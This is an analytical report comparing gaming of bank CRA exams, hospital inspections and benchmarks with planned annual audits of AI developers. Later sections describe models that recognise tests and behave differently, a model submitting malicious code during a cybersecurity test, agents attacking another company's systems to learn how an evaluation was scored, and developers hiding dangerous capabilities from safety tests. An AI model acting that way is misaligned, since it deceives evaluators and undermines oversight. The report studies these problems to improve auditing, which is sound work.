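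Nearly all of the rise came from 49 banks with more than $50 billion in assets, which received about half of the applications. Their approval rate in better-off neighbourhoods was 7.1 percentage points higher in the last quarter before an exam. In that quarter, the rate was 1.5 points lower at the 225 banks with between $1 billion and $50 billion and 1.2 points higher at the smallest banks, where it had been about 5 points lower in each of the two quarters before. Agarwal and colleagues reason that the largest banks benefit most from a good rating because they merge and open branches most often. But with only 49 banks, anything else that tends to happen at very large banks around their exams could produce the same pattern. The rise remained when they accounted for each of these banks' usual approval rate, which rules out the simplest alternative, that the banks near an exam were just more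 generous lenders.

The result depends on which date counts as the exam. When Agarwal and colleagues used the date of the examiners' report instead, the rise in approvals was much weaker, and in many comparisons loans from examined banks defaulted less often than others. They suggest that banks make safer loans once the examiners have left. They also tried longer windows around the exam and settled on three quarters because the rise stopped there, but a window chosen after looking at the data will always fit the data well.

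Dean Baker of the Center for Economic and Policy Research accepted that banks might time their lending but objected to the conclusion. In his scenario, banks neglect poorer neighbourhoods between exams and make up for it when an exam approaches, without making more loans in total. A study that compares banks near an exam with banks far from one would still find more lending near the exam. Agarwal and colleagues argue instead that their estimate is a lower bound, since the CRA may also make banks lend more all the time. Their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. If Baker's scenario is right, the exam changes when banks lend but does not help poorer borrowers overall, though he said he would be surprised if the law had no effect at all.

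A fixed schedule, not the banks, largely decided when each exam took place, so New Economic Perspectives' blog post *The latest failed effort to blame the Community Reinvestment Act* (2013) is too sweeping in its objection that an econometric study of this kind could not prove causality. The study is good evidence that some very large banks approved more mortgages around their exams, but weak evidence that they did so to get a better grade, and it does not show that banks with more approvals received better ratings. An exam may simply make people pay attention. Staff assemble loan files, executives ask about lending in poorer areas, and loan officers respond, whether or not the new loans will count toward the rating.

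### Hospitals during inspection week

Inspections of American hospitals provide a cleaner test of how scrutiny affects behavior. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, inspects them without notice every 18 to 36 months, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital patient mortality drops during Joint Commission surveys, study finds*. A hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation. Staff cannot prepare for a particular date, but they know when an inspection has begun.

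In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (2017), Barnett, Olenski and Jena studied patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. They compared patients admitted during the week of an inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before and after it. The two groups were similar in age, sex, illness and treatment, as one would expect if patients do not time their admissions around inspections.

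Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in other weeks. After adjusting for differences between patients, the estimated gap was 0.12 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about 290 fewer deaths among the 244,787 patients admitted in inspection weeks. The gap was larger in major teaching hospitals, where the death rate was 5.93 per cent in inspection weeks and 6.41 per cent in other weeks.

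The confidence interval almost reaches zero, so the researchers ran a further check. They assigned the hospitals random inspection dates 1,000 times and measured the gap each time. The real gap was larger than 99.5 per cent of the random ones. But the researchers could not explain how the hospitals saved the patients. Length of stay, a set of safety indicators, and the rates of one common hospital infection and of death after cardiac arrest did not change significantly.

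Jena told Medical Xpress (*Hospital patients less likely to die*, 2017) that an inspection is "an enormous fire drill" and that the distraction could easily have harmed patients. The Joint Commission replied in Becker's Hospital Review (*Patient mortality drops during inspections*) that hospitals should find out what they do differently that week and do it all year.

The hospital evidence is more convincing than the bank evidence in that each hospital serves as its own comparison and staff could not improve the outcome by tidying their paperwork. It also shows that, although an unannounced visit prevents a hospital from preparing in advance, inspectors still see it in a slightly better week than usual.

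### Random and scheduled inspections

Suppose that following a rule costs a firm 1 each quarter, that a bad grade costs it 10, and that an inspector can see only what the firm is doing on the day of the inspection. If the chance of an inspection in any quarter is *p*, a firm that ignores the rule saves 1 and expects to lose 10*p*. It complies when 10*p* is at least 1, so a random 10 per cent chance of inspection each quarter is enough. The table compares this schedule with others.

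| Schedule | Visits per year | Quarters in which the firm complies |
|---|---|---|
| Announced visit every year | 1 | 1 in 4 |
| Random visit, 10% chance each quarter | 0.4 | All |
| Random visit, 5% chance each quarter | 0.2 | None |
| Announced visit every five years | 0.2 | 1 in 20 |

Random inspections work better than announced ones, and with fewer visits, if the inspector can afford to visit often enough. With only one visit every five years, the threat of a random visit is too weak to change what anyone does, while an announced visit at least secures one quarter of good behaviour. The economist Edward Lazear similarly concluded in 2006 that inspections should be predictable when they are very costly and random otherwise, according to *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020).

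Varas and colleagues model a firm that cares about its reputation. The firm's quality is either high or low and tends to persist. Effort makes high quality more likely, but the public learns the true quality only when a regulator inspects. If inspections happen at fixed dates, the firm has a strong incentive to work just before each one and a weak incentive just after, a pattern they call "window dressing". The incentive is therefore stronger than the regulator needs before an inspection and too weak after it. The cheapest way to keep the firm working is to make an inspection equally likely at every moment, regardless of when the last one happened.

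Regulators also inspect to learn about quality, and a fixed schedule is better for this. Quality changes slowly, so an inspector who returned a week after the last visit would learn almost nothing new. When both purposes matter, the best policy in the model gives each firm a "holiday" from visits after an inspection. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once and the rest at random times. A firm has reason to keep working during its holiday because any drop in quality may last until the next visit. The model may explain why restaurant inspectors tend to come at random, while American aviation rules require aircraft checks at fixed intervals, such as every 400 to 600 flight hours.

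Surprise inspections may also be less necessary when firms report their own failures. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, model a regulator who wants a firm to comply and to disclose any lapse. They find that the regulator can maximize compliance by inspecting at fixed intervals and suspending inspections while the firm admits to a problem.

### Looking back, and lenient grading

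A review period lets the examiner judge the firm's conduct between exams as well as on exam day. Suppose that in the same example the examiner reads reliable records for every quarter since the last exam, so that a lapse in the first month is as visible as one in the last. A firm that ignores the rule throughout saves 1 per quarter and loses 10 at the exam. An announced exam every two years deters this, because the firm would save only 8, but one every three years does not, because it would save 12. A single lapse can also lead to others, because a firm that already expects a bad grade has no further reason to comply before the exam.

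The FDIC's longest cycles for smaller banks run from 18 to 26 quarters. Those banks would have more to gain from ignoring the rule for a whole cycle, unless examiners punish long lapses more heavily than short ones. The numbers in the example are invented, so they don't show that those banks will lend less.

All of these schedules assume that a firm that deserves a bad grade gets one. If the examiner gives a deserved bad grade only with probability *q*, the firm complies only when 10 × *p* × *q* is at least 1. At *q* = 1 in 20, a firm that ignores the rule saves 1 and expects to lose only 0.5 even if the examiner comes every quarter, so no frequency of inspection is enough to make it comply.

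Real examiners may be close to this. Thomas's regrading of small banks implied that examiners gave low ratings to only 9 to 15 per cent of the banks that deserved them. At 15 per cent, the inspector in the example would have to visit in two quarters out of three, and at 9 per cent even a visit every quarter would not be enough.

Undeserved bad grades also weaken the incentive to comply. If 5 per cent of compliant firms got bad grades when inspected, complying would lower a firm's chance of a bad grade by only 10 percentage points when *q* is 15 per cent, and the inspector would need to come every quarter. Legislators could raise the cost of a bad grade. At a cost of 30, visits in two quarters out of three would be enough even if examiners gave bad grades to only one in twenty of the firms that deserved them. But a harsher penalty also gives firms more reason to press for leniency and examiners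 more reason to hesitate.

### Annual audits of AI developers

Since AI developers in Illinois will hire their own auditors, they will know roughly when each annual audit is coming. No developer has gone through one of these audits, so researchers cannot yet look for a pattern like the one at the banks.

A developer could gain less from behaving well only around the audit if its duties leave dated records. The auditor of Larkmoor, the hypothetical developer, found a late test by comparing the date in the test log with the model's release date. An auditor could find this lapse at any time of year, but the Illinois Act sets no review period, so an auditor who read only the most recent few months of records might miss it.

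Other promises are easier to keep for a month than all year. Suppose Larkmoor promises in its safety framework that staff will review every warning of possible misuse within a day. It could assign ten extra people to the work just before the audit and move them back afterwards. Unless Larkmoor keeps the time of each review, the auditor will see only that reviews are fast in October, not that they were slow in March.

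A developer can also time a release to fall just after an audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days. If Larkmoor rushed a model's safety tests and released it the day after its auditor finished, the next audit would be a year away, and two or three successors might be out before it began. The next auditor could still criticise the release, but by then Larkmoor would have earned a year of revenue from the model, and the public would have been exposed to it for a year.

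Annual audits also suit some parts of a company better than others. Gomez and colleagues compare how quickly different audit findings become outdated. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because users keep discovering new ways around its safeguards. Findings about the systems around it, such as access controls and logging, last longer, and those about governance, such as who has the authority to stop a release, last longest.

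The paper is about internal audit, a department that checks the company's own controls and reports to its board, but outside auditors face the same problem. Gomez and colleagues consider yearly, half-yearly, quarterly and continuous audits, as well as reviews prompted by events. They favour different frequencies for different subjects. A developer might have its governance audited once a year, its security controls every quarter and its models at each release. The model audits would cost the most, since they need scarce specialists and can force the company to repeat tests before a launch.

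Under continuous auditing, software collects evidence throughout the year. It could, for example, record when staff finish each required test and alert the auditor if a model goes into use first. No period then goes unmonitored for the events the software records. In the worked example, *p* rises to 1, but *q* may stay below 1 because somebody still has to act on the alerts. An auditor who excuses nineteen lapses in twenty will deter few lapses. Software also records events better than judgements. It can show that an executive approved a release, but not that she ignored an engineer's spoken concerns. The evidence also comes from the developer's own systems, so auditors need some way to check that the records are complete.

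An auditor that visits only once a year could still surprise a developer by choosing at random what to examine. Suppose Larkmoor releases four models in a year and, after the year ends, the auditor picks one at random for a thorough check. Larkmoor would know the date of the audit but not which model to prepare, and each release would have a 25 per cent chance of selection. If careful testing costs 1 per release and a bad finding costs 10, Larkmoor has reason to test all four properly, provided the auditor would report a lapse in the chosen model at least 40 per cent of the time.

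None of this helps much with models that a company uses only internally. Before a release, employees may misuse a model, thieves may steal it, or the model may take harmful actions on the company's own systems. Gomez and colleagues write that outside assurance largely misses these risks, and that auditors may be unable to test early models because developers change them so quickly. A rule that requires an audit at each release would let a developer use a powerful model for months beforehand. Illinois requires regular summaries of internal risks, but the developers themselves will provide them. Lawmakers could instead set audit deadlines based on the day employees first get access to a model, if the company had to record that date.

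### Models that recognise a test

Even if a developer behaves consistently, its model may not. Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and worse otherwise, the model itself is engaging in strategic timing. Unlike a bank, which can look up its exam date on a published list, a model may recognise a test from its content, such as a fictional company with no history or a password left in an implausibly convenient place. Unannounced tests therefore don't solve the problem, because they can still contain these clues.

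The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. These evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A model that suspects a test may still behave as it otherwise would, so the figure does not show that the model behaved well because it suspected one, but it does make good results much harder to interpret.

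Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 test cases and the model misbehaves in none of them. At face value, this rules out a rate of misbehaviour above about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. But if the model suspected a test in 960 cases and the auditor discards those as untrustworthy, the remaining 40 rule out only rates above about 7 per cent. Even this is optimistic, since a model may recognise a test without showing any sign of it.

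An earlier test by the institute shows how this can confuse comparisons between models. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute replayed the scenario and published the results that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the lower rate doesn't show whether they had become better behaved or better at spotting tests.

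Auditors could use the design of the hospital study to compare a model's conduct in tests with its conduct in ordinary use. If a model refused 99 per cent of dangerous requests in tests but only 90 per cent of similar requests from the public, the tests would overstate how reliably it refuses them. The auditor would need access to records of real conversations, which raises questions of privacy. The comparison would work best for common behaviour, such as flattery or cheating on routine tasks, because the most dangerous requests are too rare to give the auditor many cases to compare.

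## Meeting the measure without meeting its purpose

A bank that lends steadily all year, regardless of its exam date, can still earn a better grade than it deserves through measure gaming, which means raising the measured quantity without serving the measure's purpose. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

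Gaming differs from fraud because the gamed number is true. Alder County, the hypothetical bank, would be lying to its examiners if it reported mortgages it had never made, but its figures would be correct if it bought the same number of mortgages from another lender. Gaming also differs from honest work that the measure doesn't count. If Alder County spent a year helping renters repair their credit records so that they could borrow later, its loan count would not change, and its grade would understate what it had done. Stricter counting can stop some gaming, but it usually leaves out more of this work.

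Motives are hard to observe, so researchers look for behaviour that changes exactly where the credit for it begins.

### Buying loans instead of making them

Since 1995 the lending test has given a bank the same credit for buying a mortgage as for making one. Suppose Alder County made 1,000 mortgages in the review period, 240 of them to poorer borrowers. Buying 42 more loans to poorer borrowers from a mortgage company would raise their share from 24 to 27 per cent, level with its competitors, even though those 42 families already had their mortgages. Its examiners would then have little reason to hesitate to call its lending "adequate".

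In 2001 regulators asked whether to keep treating purchased loans and new loans alike when rating banks. Consumer groups wanted them treated differently, since making a loan takes more work and a bank might buy loans only to improve its rating. Bankers replied that lenders will make more loans to poorer borrowers if they can easily sell those loans. Regulators kept the rule, and Brevoort tested the bankers' argument two decades later.

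He compared loans on either side of the 80 per cent line. A family with 79 per cent of the area's median income is much like one with 81 per cent, but only the loan to the family below the line counts. The same is true of neighbourhoods. In simplified form, he estimated the jump at the line as

*τ* = *f*₋(0) − *f*₊(0)

where *f*₋ is the trend in lending below the line, *f*₊ is the trend above it, and 0 is the line itself. He used mortgage records from 2013 to 2016 and from 2018 to 2020. He left out years in which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy many American mortgages, had buying targets that began at almost the same neighbourhood line.

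The table gives the jumps for purchases by banks in their own assessment areas, where examiners count them, and for new loans by all lenders.

| Where the line falls | Purchases as a share of lending (percentage points) | New loans (change relative to the average) |
|---|---|---|
| Between neighbourhoods, better-off borrowers | +2.7 | +0.3% |
| Between neighbourhoods, poorer borrowers | +1.5 | +1.9% |
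| Between borrowers, better-off neighbourhoods | +0.7 | −1.9% |
| Between borrowers, poorer neighbourhoods | +0.3 | −2.8% |

The first three jumps in purchases are statistically significant. Credit unions, independent mortgage companies, and banks outside their assessment areas showed no significant rise at any line. This pattern is better evidence of motive than the rise in approvals around exams, because purchases rose significantly only where they would help a grade. Across all lenders, purchases rose by 9.5 per cent at the line with the largest jump. New loans did not rise significantly anywhere.

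The estimate for new loans is too imprecise to rule out that every extra purchase led to a new loan. At the line with the largest jump, the extra purchases came to less than one loan per neighbourhood per year, while the estimate has a margin of error of more than two loans either way.

Brevoort's stronger evidence comes from tracing the purchased loans. Just below the line, lenders sold fewer loans to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and similar government-backed buyers. He roughly estimates that 3,400 sales were missing, more than enough to supply the extra 2,800 or so loans that banks bought. In a sample of one in 20 American mortgages, the share of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's loans that reached them within 60 days fell by 2 percentage points at the neighbourhood line, but the share that reached them within 120 days did not change. Banks had bought loans that were already on their way to these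 companies and delayed them by a few months at most. Such short delays give banks little time to churn loans by reselling them to one another. Interest rates at the line differed by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so borrowers did not get cheaper loans.

Banks that made the smallest share of their own loans in poorer neighbourhoods gained the most from buying loans. Brevoort calculated each bank's share of loans in these neighbourhoods with and without its purchases. On average, purchases raised the share by about half a percentage point. His estimates imply a gain of about 1.7 points for a bank whose own share was 10 points below average. Some banks that bought on a large scale gained 10 points or more, and almost all of them had own shares well below average. Giving purchased loans equal credit therefore makes weak lenders look more like strong ones, which adds to grade compression.

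Brevoort's method measures effects only near the line, so purchases might still support lending to much poorer families. He doubts this because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac already buy loans to creditworthy borrowers in those areas, and banks can easily raise their shares with the same loans. He also cannot tell whether banks would lend more if purchases did not count. If they would, the rule reduces credit in poorer neighbourhoods. If not, it has little effect on them and mainly makes the grades less accurate.

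### Known tests and chosen scores

An AI developer can raise a model's score without improving the model if the test questions are in its training data. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects that the industry used to track how well models fix software. According to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI used one AI model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification code.

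This could have happened without any developer intending it, because developers train models on the public web, where the problems and their solutions are available. OpenAI also found errors that lowered scores. Its engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model often failed and found that at least 59 per cent of them, or at least 16 per cent of the whole set, were flawed, many because the automatic checks rejected correct solutions. A model's score therefore depended on its memory and the quality of the questions as well as its skill.

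Developers can also choose which scores the public sees. On the website Chatbot Arena, people ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the votes decide each model's place on a public leaderboard. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let some developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in one month shortly before it released its Llama 4 models.

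Publishing only the highest score would inflate a developer's result even if all the versions it submitted were identical. Scores on the site can have a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10. The highest of 27 random draws is on average two standard deviations above the mean. With 27 copies of one model, the published score would therefore overstate the model's quality by about 20 points.

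Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Their simulations are harder to rely on, since the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten private versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

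Arena's *Our response* says that the identical copies differed by no more than chance would produce, and that any developer may submit as many private versions as the site has room for. Even if both points are true, the leaderboard can still mislead. Chance differences even out when a developer publishes every result, but publishing only the highest tends to inflate its score. Singh and colleagues also have a stake. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard and had asked Arena why the site showed them so seldom.

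In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, of which 0, 30 or 70 per cent came from Chatbot Arena. On 500 questions from the site, the copies won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of comparisons with a rival model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the gain was specific to the leaderboard, but a model trained on real conversations may become better at conversation, which MMLU does not test. The repetition of questions is more worrying. Of the questions that reached Cohere from the site in December 2024, 7.3 per cent came back word for word in January, so a developer with one month's data already had some of the next month's questions.

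AI agents can seek an advantage without being told to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, apparently mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored.

In a safety audit, developers can have an incentive to score low. They want high scores on programming tests, but a high score on a test of how well a model helps with biological weapons may oblige them to add safeguards or delay a release. Larkmoor, the hypothetical developer, could test several versions of a model and report the one that seemed least dangerous. It could also train the model to refuse the exact questions in a published test, though the model would still answer reworded versions. In either case, the test log would be accurate but the risk would be unchanged. An auditor who asked for the results of every run, including abandoned ones, could detect the selective reporting but not necessarily the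 narrow training.

### Choosing where examiners look

Banks have some say over which of their activities examiners count. The rules forbid an assessment area like Old Kent Bank's, which left out Detroit, but they allow other choices that can also make a bank look better.

A large bank may have dozens of assessment areas, and examiners fully review only some of them. In the exams of 50 of the largest American banks, NCRC found that the median bank received a full review in 36 per cent of its areas. Among the ten largest, the median was 24 per cent. A bank that could guess which areas examiners would choose could concentrate its efforts there, and the OCC has begun to select some areas at random. Banks may also choose whether examiners count the work of their affiliates (other companies in the same group). Of the banks that included affiliates, 76 per cent included some that financed community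 development, but only 41 per cent included any that made ordinary loans to households and businesses. This gap may only reflect the kinds of business the affiliates do.

Banks can also get credit for community development investments elsewhere in the state or region, provided that they have first met the needs of their own areas. Among the 19 banks with usable figures, NCRC found that those that invested little relative to their assets had made a median of 22 per cent of their investments outside their areas, compared with 9 per cent at banks that invested more. If examiners applied this condition, the banks that invested more would have the larger share outside.

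One west coast bank made 71 per cent of its $248 million in investments outside its areas. Most of the outside money went into mortgage-backed securities, bonds that pay out from mortgages other lenders have already made. The bank's investments totalled 1.0 per cent of its assets, above the sample's median of 0.8 per cent, but those in its own areas came to only 0.3 per cent. It had also closed 77 branches after a merger. The examiner rated it Low Satisfactory on investment and Needs to Improve on service.

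The points table does not fully support NCRC's conclusion that the bank would have failed its whole exam without the outside investments. With a High Satisfactory on lending, the bank would have received 11 points even with a Needs to Improve on investment, just enough to pass. Only a Substantial Noncompliance on investment would have lowered its score to 10 points and given it a low rating.

The sample is small, and banks have another explanation. They told regulators that competition had driven up the price of housing investments in big cities, while smaller places nearby got too little investment. NCRC also found no sign of gaming in community development loans, where banks that lent more at home also lent more elsewhere. But 60 per cent of the 50 banks were rated Outstanding on investment and only 20 per cent on lending, which suggests that the investment test is easier to satisfy.

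### Auditing a company against its own promises

A bank can choose its territory, but regulators decide what counts as good lending there, whereas an AI developer in Illinois will write most of its own standard. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the state laws focus on transparency and reporting rather than on limiting what companies may build.

Larkmoor tested one model nine days after its release. To avoid another deviation, it could test earlier. It could also amend the framework to promise tests within 14 days of release and publish the change with a justification. The next auditor would then find no deviation, even if Larkmoor again tested a model nine days after release.

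Vague promises are also easier to keep than precise ones. A developer that promises to answer every misuse warning within a day, and does so 95 per cent of the time, has to explain a deviation, while one that promises "timely" answers and takes a week may not. If customers and investors read only the auditor's conclusion, the faster company looks worse, and its lawyers will advise it to promise less.

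A developer's safety framework can change often. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) lists revisions in October 2024 and in March and May 2025. Version 3.0 followed in February 2026 and version 3.1 in April, and Anthropic updated the policy's web page again in May. An auditor reviewing the company's conduct in 2026 would have to apply at least three versions of the policy.

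The February revision changed the policy's substance, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update so far. The earlier policy tied each level of capability to safeguards the company would need to have in place. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, and an executive argued that a company should not bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

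No law required an audit at the time and the company announced the change, so this was not an attempt to get past an auditor. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and the new policy provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. The reason for a change makes no difference to a compliance audit, though. An auditor could have faulted Anthropic for continuing to train when the old policy required a pause, but after the revision the same conduct would have broken no promise.

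A bank that sets its own goals in a strategic plan needs its regulator's approval. The Illinois Act requires a developer to publish its framework, but nobody has to approve it.

### Keeping below the size limit

A firm can also stay small enough to escape the full examination. Under the 1995 rules, banks with less than $250 million in assets faced fewer tests and less frequent exams, and did not have to report where they made small-business loans. A bank kept this lighter treatment if its assets were below the limit at the end of either of the two previous years.

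Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra (2022), in *Strategically Staying Small*, checked whether banks held back their growth to qualify. They sorted banks into narrow brackets by size and calculated

*B* = Σ (*n*ⱼ − *n̂*ⱼ)

where *n*ⱼ is the number of banks in bracket *j* between 1996 and 2004, *n̂*ⱼ is the number that would have been there if the pattern from before the reform had continued, and the sum covers the brackets from $200 million to $250 million. The result was 598 more year-end balance sheets in that range than expected. A second method, which fits a smooth curve to the sizes of the other banks, gave 410. This amounts to roughly 45 to 65 banks in an average year, out of several thousand.

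The timing and location of the clustering make avoidance a convincing explanation. Banks did not cluster below $250 million before the reform, or below $150 million or $350 million after it. The cluster disappeared in 2005, when regulators gave banks just above the limit a lighter exam.

The banks avoided the full exam by growing more slowly, mostly by lending less. After the reform, banks that had held between $200 million and $250 million in 1994 grew 4.4 percentage points a year more slowly than others of similar size, while the average bank grew by about 6 per cent. Relative to other loans, their rejection rate rose by 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points for loans that Cespedes and colleagues classed as helping a bank's CRA record. Other banks did not make up for the reduced lending. In counties where the slower-growing banks had more branches, the number of patents granted to individual inventors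 fell by 4.1 to 4.4 per cent, although the link between a bank's exam category and patenting is indirect.

Cespedes and colleagues define poorer borrowers and neighbourhoods as those below 50 per cent of the area's median income, while the CRA's line is 80 per cent, so their rejection figures cover only some of the loans that examiners count. If the pattern holds for the rest, a rule that required more lending from larger banks reduced lending to some of the people it was meant to help.

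The evidence does not establish whether the banks were avoiding a one-time cost, such as new reporting systems, or a continuing one. The 2005 rules created a middle category with a simpler exam for banks with up to $1 billion in assets, and no cluster formed below that limit. Banks of that size had already paid to prepare for the full exam, so the absence of a cluster suggests a one-time cost. But the banks that stayed below $250 million earned more on their loans, which fits a continuing cost better.

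Whether the cost is mostly one-time matters for the 2026 proposal to raise the limit for the full exam to $10 billion. If it is, banks that already take the full exam will have little reason to shrink to escape it. Banks that have never taken it may still stop growing before they reach the limit. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, also has a threshold at $10 billion, and Cespedes and colleagues cite several studies that found banks slowed their growth as they approached it. A second rule at $10 billion would give banks more reason to stay below that size.

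### Size limits for AI developers

Illinois requires audits only of developers that exceed both 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that any such threshold is imperfect because it puts each company on one side or the other, while most risks vary continuously. Legislators have to compromise between what makes a developer risky and what officials can measure.

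Computing power used in training is easy to measure, but a developer can get around limits based on it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), existing rules count the computing power used to train a model, and none attaches duties to inference, the computing a model uses when it answers. The paper cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways to reach a frontier model's abilities while staying below the limit: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model after training, or letting it use far more computing power on each answer. Illinois counts a developer's further training of an existing model, which narrows the fine-tuning route but does not cover inference.

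Brundage and colleagues use computing power in early training as their example of a proxy that can go wrong. But they accept that imperfect proxies are easier to administer and more predictable for companies, and they want legislators to be able to revise the proxies.

These are routes a developer could take, so they are weaker evidence of gaming than the banks' observed behaviour. Researchers could see banks cluster below a limit because there were thousands of banks. With only a dozen AI developers, the sizes of their models could not show whether one had trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations to avoid the law or because it needed no more.

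The revenue limit is harder to game profitably. A company with $490 million in revenue would have to turn away customers to avoid an audit, and the lost growth would cost it far more than the audit. Splitting the company would not help, since Illinois counts affiliates' revenue. But the limit can exempt a dangerous developer that never tried to avoid it. A research company with billions from investors and few customers could train a very capable model without having to hire an auditor.

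### Remedies and their costs

An evaluator can keep test questions secret so that nobody trains on them. OpenAI recommends tests written privately by experts and graded by trained reviewers, but calls this approach resource-intensive. In February 2026 it recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with a harder set of problems, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models went from solving 23.3 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's public problems to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and that about 30 per cent of the problems were faulty. A test that models master in eight months would be out of date before the next annual audit. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Checking the test also took a lot of work, with five engineers reviewing each of 286 suspect problems.

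Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI could look for errors in SWE-Bench Pro because it could read the questions and the automatic checks, but few outsiders could do the same with a private test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts both Chatbot Arena and commercial leaderboards such as Scale AI's as private evaluators, because each hides some part of its process. Questions also don't stay secret for long if the model runs on the developer's computers, since the developer receives every question. An auditor could use each question only once, or run the model on machines the developer does not control. Both would cost more, and the second would require the developer to trust the auditor with the model, its most valuable property.

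Singh and colleagues propose that leaderboards publish every score, forbid developers to withdraw any, and limit private testing to perhaps three versions at a time. These rules would remove the advantage of picking the best result. In safety audits, publishing every result might discourage developers from testing early versions, which are the most likely to produce embarrassing results. Giving the full record to the auditor and only a summary to the public would reduce that risk.

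Outcome measures come closer to the purpose. If examiners counted only new loans, Alder County would fall back from 27 to 24 per cent, and Brevoort's evidence suggests that its neighbourhoods would lose little. New loans are still an imperfect measure, because a bank can win a borrower who would otherwise have gone to a competitor. An auditor of AI developers could measure how often people get round a model's safeguards after release, but the results would arrive only after the public had faced the risk.

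For frameworks that companies write themselves, auditors could apply the strictest version in force during the year, or list every change that weakened a promise. But if auditors held companies to old promises, companies would have another reason to promise little, and some old rules should be dropped. A minimum standard set by government would avoid this because companies could not lower it. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow development without regulation, which is in effect an argument for such a standard. Officials would need the expertise to write the standard and keep it current, and companies that now do more than the minimum might do less.

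Examiners with discretion can refuse credit for conduct that satisfies a rule but defeats its purpose. But discretion also let examiners count the west coast bank's outside investments. A fixed cap on such investments would be harder to bend, but NCRC considers any figure arbitrary. The median bank in its study had placed about 13 per cent of its investments outside its areas, and a cap at that level would stop a bank that had served its own areas well from helping a poor county with no bank. NCRC would rather have regulators collect data on these investments every year and use the data to decide whether a bank has done enough in its own areas.

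An auditor of an AI developer could similarly use discretion to report that Larkmoor kept its promises but that they were too weak. The Illinois Act asks auditors to recommend improvements, but only to the company's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance". An auditor who thought that 14 days was too long to wait for a safety test would have to stretch the meaning of those words to say so.

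## Who chooses, pays and trains the auditor

An auditor who told Larkmoor, the hypothetical developer, that its promises were too weak would be criticising a client that could hire another auditor next year. Examiner capture, in which graders come to serve the firms they grade, can happen through money, careers, familiarity or dependence on access, even without a bribe.

Money matters most when the firm pays the grader and is free to stop. Careers matter when graders hope to work for the firms they grade. Access matters when graders need the firm's permission to do their work, because they may lose the next invitation if they write a harsh report. Familiarity can develop without any of these, because a grader who deals with the same managers for years may start to see the firm's problems as they do. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone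 and colleagues, 2013) cites research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

A bank cannot choose its individual examiners, and the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge banks for on-site examinations. At those agencies, capture would have to work mainly through careers and familiarity. An auditor hired by an AI developer is also exposed to capture through selection and payment.

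### The friendly regulator

Thomas explained inflated CRA ratings with what he called the "Friendly Regulator Hypothesis". He argues that because the rules define ratings in words, examiners have discretion and can usually defend passing a weak bank. In his account, a low rating often leads to a confrontation with the bank's managers at the closing meeting, and angry bankers may complain to the examiner's superiors or file a formal appeal. A generous rating makes the job easier and less stressful. Examiners therefore gain little by being strict, and Thomas expects them to inflate ratings. In a note, he adds that cynics see the job as a stepping stone to better-paid work as a bank's compliance officer or as a consultant.

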